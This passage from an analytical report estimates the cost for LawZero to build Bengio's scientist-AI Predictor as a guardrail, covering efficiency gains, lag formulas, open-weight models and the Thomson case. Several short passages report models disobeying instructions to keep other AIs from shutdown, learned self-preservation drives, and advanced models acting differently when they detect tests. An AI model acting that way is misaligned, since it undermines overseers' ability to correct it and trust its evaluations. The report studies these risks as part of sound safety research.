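Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared models at different sizes. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, can refer directly to each earlier word. In small training runs, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extended to the compute levels of 2017, the trend implies that an LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

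A little algebra shows why the advantage grows. A language model's error, above a floor that no model can get below, falls roughly as a power of its training compute C. Write the error as aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with C, the LSTM needs f times as much compute, where

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

If α and β are equal, the last exponent is zero and the advantage is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the advantage grows with the size of the run. For instance, if β were a third larger than α, f would grow as the cube root of compute, and a run a thousand times larger would have ten times the advantage. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation.

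Gundlach and colleagues identify one other, a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. From 2020, many developers followed a rule by Kaplan and colleagues that favored larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but following the older one wastes more and more compute as runs grow.

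Extended to the compute levels of 2023, which the paper takes to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the results account for a gain of

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the corrected rule 3.7, and the other innovations, including mixtures of experts, 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected rule, the two scale-dependent innovations, account for 88% of this combined gain. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

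The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a total gain of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the revised text. The first version extended the extrapolation to what it called the 2025 compute frontier, where the two innovations contributed 91% of the gain. This frontier reflects the trend among notable models in general, rather than the largest run of the year. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of what DeepSeek used for V3. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

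Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones. But at the illustrative prices used earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, 2 × 10²³ FLOP costs less than US$300,000. By that standard LawZero is a large developer and would get nearly all the benefit of the transformer and the corrected rule, while developers training tiny models would miss out.

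LawZero would be at a disadvantage with the next scale-dependent innovation. Suppose a new method gave a 1.2-fold efficiency gain at 10²⁴ FLOP and a 3-fold gain at 10²⁶. A laboratory testing it at the smaller scale might dismiss the gain as noise, and even after reading about the method would benefit much less than the leaders. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. Its value became clear as models grew. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, still more than most outsiders can afford.

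### How fast efficiency improves on a fixed budget

If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, a developer whose training runs stay the same size will see slower progress. Steven Byrnes makes this point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If developers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025, the usual method would record about 39% a year of algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

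Byrnes thinks that changes to the learning algorithm since the transformer, apart from Chinchilla scaling, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He also doubts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess that gains run at about 4× a year, and suspects that it counts some progress twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, its utilization might drop from 60% to 40% because the chips have to wait for each other. Engineers may then bring it back to 60%. One could call that a 1.5× gain, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would be counting it again.

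Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. His case against the 3× figure rests entirely on Gundlach and colleagues, so it is only as strong as their extrapolation, which Epoch AI finds suggestive but a big stretch. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the first version of the paper extended their trend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better data themselves, and they left out reinforcement learning. They warn that more careful tuning of the LSTM could change the result.

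Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used the first version to separate the effect of time from that of scale. Between 2017 and 2025, the projected efficiency gain is 21,400× if training runs grow as they did in reality, but only 155× if they stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles every 13 months (1.9× a year) instead of every 7 (3.3× a year). Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer, a one-time change. Forethought also suspects that the true dependence on scale is stronger, because other studies have found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute.

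The most recent experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), does not use an LSTM. They trained small models on combinations of model recipes and training text, using one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better text cut it by a factor of 12. Moving from the oldest recipe and text to the newest gave an overall efficiency gain of 1.57× a year.

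Patel and Han expect their figure to be too low for large models, because some methods only help at scale or with long documents. They left out synthetic data and the text that companies commission from experts. But large models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They tested on ten fairly easy sets of questions, and a programming test might have given a different rate.

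The result supports Beren Millidge's earlier argument, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. This partly helps followers, because the datasets in the experiment are public and anyone can use them without repeating the work. But the text that leading companies buy from experts is not public, and DeepSeek's founder reportedly complained that he could not afford to buy it on the scale that American companies do.

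Byrnes gives an example of how much the cost of catching up can fall. OpenAI spent about US$43,000 on the final training run for GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for US$73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and fitting the software to the chips 2.5. By that guess, the improvements other than hardware cut the cost by 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. This is a saving in catching up, because a model at GPT-2's level is no longer competitive.

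### Who benefits from an efficiency gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide a simple model of this. Money i buys an amount of compute f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware, and compute b yields a performance f_a(b), which depends on the algorithms. A developer's performance is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

When hardware or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over US$1,000 in 2017 and US$5 in 2021. By then, someone with US$5 could reach that accuracy, and someone with US$1,000 could train a better classifier.

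In a simple model, a company, a small laboratory and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget. The company has the largest and the hobbyist the smallest. As efficiency improves, the company reaches a new capability first, the laboratory some time later and the hobbyist last. By the time the laboratory reaches it, the same improvements have given the company more advanced capabilities. Efficiency gains in this model make older capabilities available to more people, but the company still has the newest ones.

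The leaders' budgets have also grown. OpenAI spent about US$4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to US$100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. Josephson quotes Amodei's argument that more intelligent systems are so valuable that when efficiency gains make training cheaper, companies spend more and put the whole saving into smarter models.

The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a leader gains nothing by doing better. Pilz and colleagues also mention filters for harmful text, where a modest language model may already catch most cases. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, everyone else can catch up. This would help with a scientific tool that has a fixed, achievable target, but less with a guardrail for agents, because the agents' plans keep getting harder to judge.

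Data on real models fit this account well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general test, to their training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers was worth a 7.5× increase in training compute between the first and last parts of that period, or between 3× and 4× per year.

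At the frontier, compute mattered far more than anything else. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2, the best in the first part. Compute explained 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Efficiency mattered much more for lower-scoring models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. Efficiency gains can therefore greatly reduce the cost of an ordinary model while doing little for a company that wants the best one.

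### How long a follower has to wait

These effects can be put into a formula. Let a program spend B on training and the leader C, and let efficiency improve by a factor e each year. The program matches what the leader can do today when B × eᵗ = C, so the wait in years is

t = ln(C/B) / ln e.

If the leader spends ten times as much, the wait is 2.1 years at e = 3, 0.8 years at e = 16 and 0.6 years at e = 60. If chips also get cheaper, so that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, e = 3 becomes 3.9 in money terms and the wait falls from 2.1 to 1.7 years.

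But the leader does not stand still. Suppose its spending grows by a factor g each year while the program's stays flat. After t years the program has the equivalent of B × eᵗ in today's terms. The leader passed that level at the time s when C × (ge)ˢ = B × eᵗ. Solving for s and subtracting it from t gives the program's lag,

lag = [ln(C/B) + t ln g] / ln(ge).

The table applies both formulas to a tenfold gap in spending, with the leader's spending growing 2.5-fold a year.

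| Efficiency gain per year | Wait to match today's leader | Lag now | Lag after two years of flat funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 5.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |

The program falls further behind in every row, although its own models keep improving. At e = 3, its lag grows by a little under half a year each year. If its funding also grew 2.5-fold a year, the lag would stay at 1.1 years.

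It is unclear how fast the leaders' spending is growing now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year, spending would be growing 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending on research compute, US$5 billion in 2024 and a projected US$9 billion in 2025, imply growth of only 1.8-fold. The table's figure of 2.5 lies between these two rates.

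The choice hardly affects the lag after two years at e = 3, which stays between 2.0 and 2.1 years for any of these values. After 2.1 years the program reaches what the leader can do today, so it is then 2.1 years behind, however much the leader has spent in the meantime. But if the leader spends faster, it will be further ahead in capability by then.

LawZero faces a gap of more than tenfold. If it received its full Canadian and German funding over two years, it would have about US$108 million a year to cover all its costs. If it spent US$90 million of that on compute, OpenAI's projected US$9 billion would still be 100 times as much. The wait to match that leader would be 4.2 years at e = 3, 2.0 years at e = 10 and 1.1 years at e = 60. At e = 3, the lag would start at 2.3 years and grow to 3.2 years after two years of flat funding. The formula assumes that LawZero trains its own models from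 scratch and that efficiency gains for language models also apply to the Predictor, and either assumption could be false.

### Methods the leaders keep secret

The formulas also assume that a follower can use every new method as soon as the leader does. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019, but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected this secrecy to widen the gap between leader and follower.

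If a follower gets each method d years late, its lag increases by d × ln e / ln(ge). With e = 3 and g = 2.5, a six-month delay adds about three months to the lag. This increase matters much less than a tenfold gap in spending.

Other developers may take about six months to catch up with a leading company. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, the others work out how it did so and catch up, and another advance reopens the gap.

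Mertens and colleagues did find that some developers got as much from their compute as less efficient developers would have got from 61 times as much. But the differences were greatest among small models, and Microsoft, which had the highest figure, is known for small models trained largely on synthetic data. The more and less efficient models from the same company also differed by a factor of 41. So a company's secrets can't explain all the variation in efficiency, and at the frontier they explained little of the difference in performance.

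Leaders can also copy followers. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save compute, OpenAI can use it on a much larger budget. A follower that learns of a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it, which may take three months. Epoch AI concludes that neither inventing methods nor copying them is likely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

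Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, looks more promising, because it helps followers far more than leaders. The follower gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it, and analysts who count only the follower's compute record the saving as an efficiency gain. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

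How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The smaller models DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 needed several times less compute to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, but at least hundreds of times less on mathematics. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks a severalfold saving is plausible and a tenfold saving unlikely. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training text, partly through distillation.

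In the formula, distillation reduces the gap once. A fivefold saving turns a tenfold gap into a twofold one and cuts the wait at e = 3 from 2.1 years to about 8 months. Applying the same saving at e = 16 or e = 60 would count it twice, because those estimates come from real models that had often learned from stronger ones.

Distillation also depends on a leader's model. It brings a follower closer to an existing capability but does not show how to go beyond it, and a company can keep its strongest model private. LawZero also has reason to be cautious because it would be training on answers from the kind of model whose implicit agency it wants to avoid.

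### Tests that flatter followers

A follower knows which tests people will use to compare it with the leader, and can choose its training data accordingly. A single test can also make a model seem closer to the leader than it is. The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, not far below R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on the science questions, less than half of R1's 71.5%.

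Narrow training for tests may also explain some of the fastest estimates of efficiency gains. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to reach their low fixed score fell by a factor of 8,000 instead of 50. Good general methods are unlikely to account for all of that drop. Epoch AI expects narrow training to inflate the estimates only somewhat, since newer models also improve on tasks they were not trained for, but it has no good way to measure the effect.

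The lag formula can be roughly checked against observed lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, on an index that combines many tests. Open-weight models as a group have been only about four months behind in 2026. If Chinese developers have had a tenth of the leaders' compute throughout, a seven-month lag implies that the leaders' compute and efficiency together improved 52-fold a year. Dividing by the fivefold growth in training compute leaves an efficiency gain of about 10× a year, which matches Epoch AI's best guess.

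DeepSeek's private assessment is very different. According to the leaked minutes, it told investors that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. A lag of 15 months with a twentyfold gap implies a combined improvement of only 11-fold a year, and an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold. This calculation is crude, and the minutes may not be accurate. But DeepSeek knows more about its models' weaknesses than a public index can show, so a laboratory planning a budget would be safer assuming that efficiency improves two- or threefold a year rather than tenfold. At that rate, LawZero, with its hundredfold gap, would have to wait at least four years to match today's leader, instead of two.

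## What can be built on an open-weight model, and what is lost?

The four-year wait to match today's leader applies if LawZero trains its own model from scratch. It could instead download an open-weight model that is only months behind the best closed ones and train it further. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, did this in 2026 and reported results close to those of leading closed models. A drawback for scientist AI is that Bengio's safety proof does not cover a model that began as a language model.

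### What a developer inherits

Anyone who downloads a model's weights benefits from the computation that produced them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At DeepSeek V3's cost per operation, repeating that training run would cost about US$9 million, not including the experiments that led to it.

Open weights also let researchers inspect and alter a model's internal signals. LawZero's *Research* page describes a study of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a text, the researchers either erased some of its internal signals at one sentence or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often identified the sentence with perfect accuracy. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model because they can access it only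 through its owner's servers.

How much a developer can change depends mostly on how much further training they do. A light method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, for example, it might train two thin tables, one 4,096 × 16 and the other 16 × 4,096, and add their product to the original. This requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, usually on thousands of example answers or on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Continued training on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens can add knowledge of whole fields.

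In the most extensive retraining, a developer might train an open-weight model on trillions of tokens, about as many as the original training used. This eliminates the saving because each token costs the same as it would in a new model of that size, and the old weights only provide a better starting point. LawZero therefore saves money only if it retrains lightly, which leaves much of the old model in place.

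### How far behind the best open models are

The Artificial Analysis Progress Index scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a closed model had first reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

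Other general measures give similar or longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 is four months if an open model counts as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, and six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

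The gap tends to be wider on particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that, on a set of cybersecurity tests, Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

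Most of these figures are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3, the forerunner of K3.1 Pro, significantly below the newest closed models on hacking tasks, although it was only 95 days behind at release by Raschka's method.

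The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and further behind in pretraining (the text-prediction stage) than in the later stages. If so, LawZero would be building on the weaker part of K3, because it wants a model's general knowledge, not its training as an agent.

A developer also falls further behind the frontier while it builds its product. Thomson Reuters started from a Qwen model that it considers broadly comparable to the frontier models of November 2025, and announced the finished product nine months later.

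### The Thomson models

Thomson Reuters built its two Thomson models on Alibaba's Qwen models with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters. In *Thomson*, the company's technical report, Chen, Parker and colleagues say that at most three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the project, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any stage. Development took three months from the first experiments with the larger Qwen model. They estimate that the larger Thomson's final training run cost under US$450,000 and the whole project about US$40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. All these figures, and the test results below, are the company's own.

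The run used 87,842 chip-hours, so the company's estimate implies a price of about US$5 per chip-hour. The table uses that price to divide the larger model's cost.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on 200 billion tokens | 36,300 | US$186,000 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 1,000 | US$5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the models that graded answers | 50,500 | US$259,000 |

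For the continued training, Thomson Reuters and DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, picked 200 billion tokens from more than 19 trillion. About a third came from Thomson Reuters's archive of court rulings, contracts, regulations and news. Another third was rewritten versions of those documents. One rewrite turned a dense court opinion into a short lesson that separated the legal questions from the findings and ended with questions and answers. The rest was general text, included to preserve what the model had learned in its original training.

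The rewriting is useful evidence for LawZero because contextualization also requires rewriting text in bulk. It suggests that a small team can rewrite tens of billions of tokens. Contextualization is more demanding, however, because a model that rewrote claims as facts would put falsehoods into the training data.

Forgetting was the main technical problem. Continued training made the model better at law but damaged abilities it had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions. Low-rank adaptation and gentler training reduced the damage, but the model then learned less law too. Chen and colleagues got the best results by training hard and then blending the new weights with the old:

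merged weights = (1 − w) × old weights + w × retrained weights,

where w is between 0 and 1. A small w keeps more of the old model.

This remedy would suit LawZero badly, because blending restores lost abilities by bringing back the old weights, which would probably also bring back the tendency to imitate people. LawZero's design also rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that took more than half of Thomson's chip-hours.

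The report's FLOP count deserves less trust than its chip-hours. It gives 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the continued training, on the assumption that the chips ran at 85% of their top speed. The larger model uses 17 billion parameters per token, so if it read the 200 billion tokens once, the usual rule gives

6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP,

about a twelfth as much. The chips would then have averaged about 7% of their top speed, and the 85% may measure how often they were busy. A laboratory that budgeted by FLOP and assumed DeepSeek's efficiency could underestimate its bill several times over.

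### How good Thomson is

The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5% on 24 benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model it was built on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.0% and Kimi K3 75.7%. On a test of legal work by agents, Thomson's score rose from 70.6% to 85.7%, just below that of Opus 4.8. In coding, which the company did not target, its score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, far below K3's 66.8%.

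The average makes Thomson look somewhat better than it is. Thirteen of the 24 benchmarks cover law, tax and journalism, the fields it was built for. More than half of its gain over Qwen comes from two of the other 11, political neutrality (from 51.5% to 97.3%) and handling long documents (from 53.0% to 75.3%). Without the neutrality test, Thomson and K3 would be almost level, at 77.7% and 77.6%. The comparison also omits Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

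In a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, legal and other experts preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in 53% to 62% of comparisons. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search only the open web. The study therefore shows that a specialist with good sources can build a better product for its field, but not necessarily a better model.

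Kardos-Nyheim (2026) argues in *How we built Thomson* that the scarce inputs were the company's archive and people who could judge the answers, and that compute was not the main constraint. The company has used less than a tenth of the archive, and senior lawyers worked full-time for months writing lists of what a correct answer must contain. The final run took only about 1% of the budget, which supports this view. LawZero has no comparable archive or staff of editors, so it would have to build or buy the equivalent for contextualized data.

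### An academic model made by a lighter edit

Imperial College London made a model called Snowdon from the same Qwen models, in a research laboratory it shares with Thomson Reuters. The aim was to replace the political slant of the originals with the principles of the Public AI Constitution, a document that anyone can help write. Thomson Reuters then used Snowdon as the starting point for Thomson.

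The Imperial group began with an edit that needs no training. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over prompts that brought out the slant, did the same for neutral prompts, and took the difference as a direction v of length 1. In its simplest form, the edit changes a table of weights W to

W′ = W − λ v vᵀW.

This removes a fraction λ of whatever the table adds along v. If λ is 0.8, a signal of strength 10 along that direction drops to 2. The group refined the formula to apply the correction mostly where it would least disturb the model's other outputs, and finished with a short round of training on pairs of answers.

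This took 210 chip-hours for the larger model, or about US$1,100 at Thomson's price. Scores on a test of contested geopolitical topics rose by about 75 points out of 100, while the average on 18 general benchmarks stayed within a point of its starting value.

In the broader comparison by Chen and colleagues, the larger Snowdon did worse than the original Qwen on some tests. It scored 78.8% on resistance to adversarial prompts, against Qwen's 95.9%, and 56.3% on the legal agent test, against 70.6%. Thomson's later training recovered most or all of these losses. Still, a cheap edit can appear harmless on the tests its developers checked and make the model worse in other ways. The edit also changes what the model says about politics, which differs from making it estimate what is true.

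### Why Bengio's guarantees require a fresh start

Bengio told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that his mathematical guarantees hold only if the model is trained from scratch. Further training an existing model could give empirical evidence that it is honest, but no proof. He still thinks this is worth trying and expects it will probably be good enough for an early guardrail.

The proof relies on a new network having random weights, with which it could carry out a difficult and harmful plan only by extraordinary luck. Training then penalizes departures from the Bayesian posterior, including those that a harmful plan would require. Bengio concludes that the finished Predictor has an exponentially small chance of achieving such a plan.

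A Predictor built on an existing language model may make errors that share a cause. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a harmful plan would get past the guardrail only if the Predictor underestimated the danger on 100 particular questions. If a random network had a one-half chance of making that error on each question, independently of the others, the chance of all 100 errors would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. But a language model that had learned a drive to preserve itself might make all 100 errors for the same reason, in which case they would not be independent and that figure would not apply.

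Bengio thinks language models pick up drives from the people they imitate, including the urge to protect others like themselves. He points to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to keep other AIs from being shut down, behavior that is hard to explain as a search for reward. He suggests that LawZero start from a base model, one that has only been through pretraining. This could avoid most of the goals that come from later training to please graders, but the model would still have the drives learned by imitating people.

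An existing model has also been trained on trillions of tokens without contextualizing labels. It would have to learn the labels after that training, and on an unfamiliar question it might revert to predicting what a person would write.

In principle, enough further training could make the starting point irrelevant, since the objective has a single best solution, but nobody knows how much would be enough. Chen and colleagues cite early evidence that some properties from pretraining resist later changes. They are not worried, because they see little reason for a developer to make harmless properties hard to remove. Their argument is less reassuring for LawZero, which wants to remove tendencies that no developer put there on purpose.

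A guardrail built on an open-weight model would also be less independent of the agents it checks. Scientist AI is appealing as a monitor partly because it doesn't share those agents' origins. If the guardrail and the agent both began as language models trained on much the same text, they may share blind spots.

### The experiments LawZero plans

In one of two kinds of experiment that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualized data. It would then compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same text. This would be a fair test of the method, but the models would be too small to compete with anything on the market.

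In the other, LawZero would take a larger pretrained model and continue training it with scientist AI's objective. LawZero would measure deception and general ability during this training, hoping that deception would fall steadily and ability would not decline. Bengio wants to use the results to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for a full-scale model trained from scratch.

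As of late November 2026, LawZero had listed no results from either experiment among its publications. Bengio did report one preliminary finding, without numbers, that most open-weight models did worse on standard benchmarks after his team fine-tuned them even slightly, on any material. He suspects the models' developers had trained them too closely to the tests, which fits Epoch AI's observation about private tests.

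Ordinary forgetting could also explain the drop, as Thomson's experience shows. LawZero could separate the two causes by training one copy of a model on the contextualized text and another on the same text without labels. If both copies lost the same amount of ability, scientist AI's objective would not be the cause. Without this control, the experiment could overstate how much the method reduces a model's ability.

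Measuring honesty is harder. Bengio says the most advanced models can detect tests and behave differently during them. A retrained model might therefore score well on deception tests while keeping its old tendencies, and the proof that could have ruled this out would not apply.

### Relying on other companies' weights

Licenses are the easiest part of this dependence to manage, because LawZero can pick a model with permissive terms. Epoch AI classes Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 as unrestricted but lists limits on the use of Google's Gemma 4 31B.

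Missing training data is a more serious problem. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. LawZero therefore can't contextualize the text that such a model learned from, or check it for errors and test questions. A model's answers can also reflect its origins. On Thomson Reuters's test of political neutrality, two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Kimi K3, scored 31.3% and 33.5%, while the closed American models scored between 82% and 94%. Country of origin doesn't determine the score, since GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 91.0%. But a system meant to estimate what is true shouldn't start with a bias that its developer can't trace.

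Some developers release a model's training data and code along with its weights. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that did this for a national model it trained on public supercomputers. LawZero's comparison of small models needs this kind of release because both models have to learn from the same text. For larger models, LawZero may have to choose between the strongest weights and a model whose training data it can inspect.

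LawZero also cannot be sure that companies will keep releasing the weights of their best models. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba published the weights of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 but offered the stronger Qwen3.6 Plus only through its own servers. Meta, which once led open releases with Llama, also withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model in April 2026. However, Mozilla reported in September that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights and that the US government had considered banning them but decided against it.

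Pressure for restrictions could return as open models become more dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on unpatched versions, at about US$1,000 per attack.

Chinese policy matters too, since most of the strongest open weights come from China. AsiaOne reported that the export controls Beijing drafted in October 2026 exempt technology already released as open source and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. Existing downloads therefore look safe, but future releases may need official approval.

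If releases stopped, LawZero could keep using the last model it had downloaded. Chen and colleagues expect developers in this position to build each new model on their own previous one, so that the original supplier matters less over time. But they would have to pay for every further improvement themselves, while the leading developers kept improving their own models.

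## Do efficiency gains for language models carry over to a Bayesian predictor?

Many efficiency gains should carry over, because a Predictor would run on the same chips and use the same kind of neural network as a language model. But it differs in its training text, objective and way of answering hard questions, and nobody has published a test of how those differences affect the gains. Whether the gains carry over matters most if LawZero trains from scratch, as Bengio's safety proof requires, because it could then save money only by training more efficiently.

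### The case for similar costs

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientist AI needs only a new training objective and a new way of presenting the data. It uses the same raw text as a language model and the same gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. The method works with any network design, so LawZero can use other groups' improvements to transformers, such as better memory or ways to keep learning after release. He therefore doesn't expect the cost to differ much from a language model's, apart from the expense of testing the new objective and scaling it up.

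Bengio expects a Predictor to be more capable than a language model trained with the same data and compute, because it has to reason in separate statements that it can check, and because knowledge of causes holds up better when circumstances change. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because companies would presumably have invested in such a method already. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing with each other to consider another approach. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so only the second explanation still applies.

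Bengio and colleagues also argue that the new format loses none of a language model's knowledge. For a text that begins "The capital of France is", one can ask the Predictor for the probability that the next word is "Paris", then "Lyon", and so on through the vocabulary. A Predictor that gets all these probabilities right has reproduced the language model's output. They conclude that a successful Predictor can match a language model with the same architecture, data and compute. However, the argument assumes a Predictor that is already close to its target. It doesn't show that training would get there on the same compute, and they have not tested this.

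Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect the opposite. They compared seven ways of making AI safe and found that scientist AI avoids more kinds of failure than most, but they think systems trained this way will probably be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. They offer no calculation, and they were judging the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, in which a world model generates theories and a separate inference machine answers questions. The 2026 version stays closer to an ordinary language model, which makes Bengio's estimate more believable than it was, though neither side has experimental evidence.

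### An objective without an algorithm

Developers can train a language model by checking each prediction against the next word in the text, but nobody can look up or compute the Bayesian posterior that the Predictor is supposed to match.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses. A model that fits the data as closely as possible puts the chance of heads at 100%. A Bayesian who started out thinking every bias equally likely puts it at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%, because three tosses can't rule out a fair coin. After 3,000 heads in a row, the two answers are almost the same. The Bayesian posterior therefore differs most from the best fit when there is little evidence, which is also when a guardrail most needs to be cautious.

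Bengio and colleagues require an objective J with

J(Pₙ) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q,

where Pₙ is the posterior. They do not supply a formula for J that a programmer could implement. Their paper specifies requirements and proves a result about training that meets them, but it contains no finished algorithm, and it leaves the efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. Any estimate of the Predictor's training cost, including Bengio's, is therefore a guess about a procedure that nobody has published.

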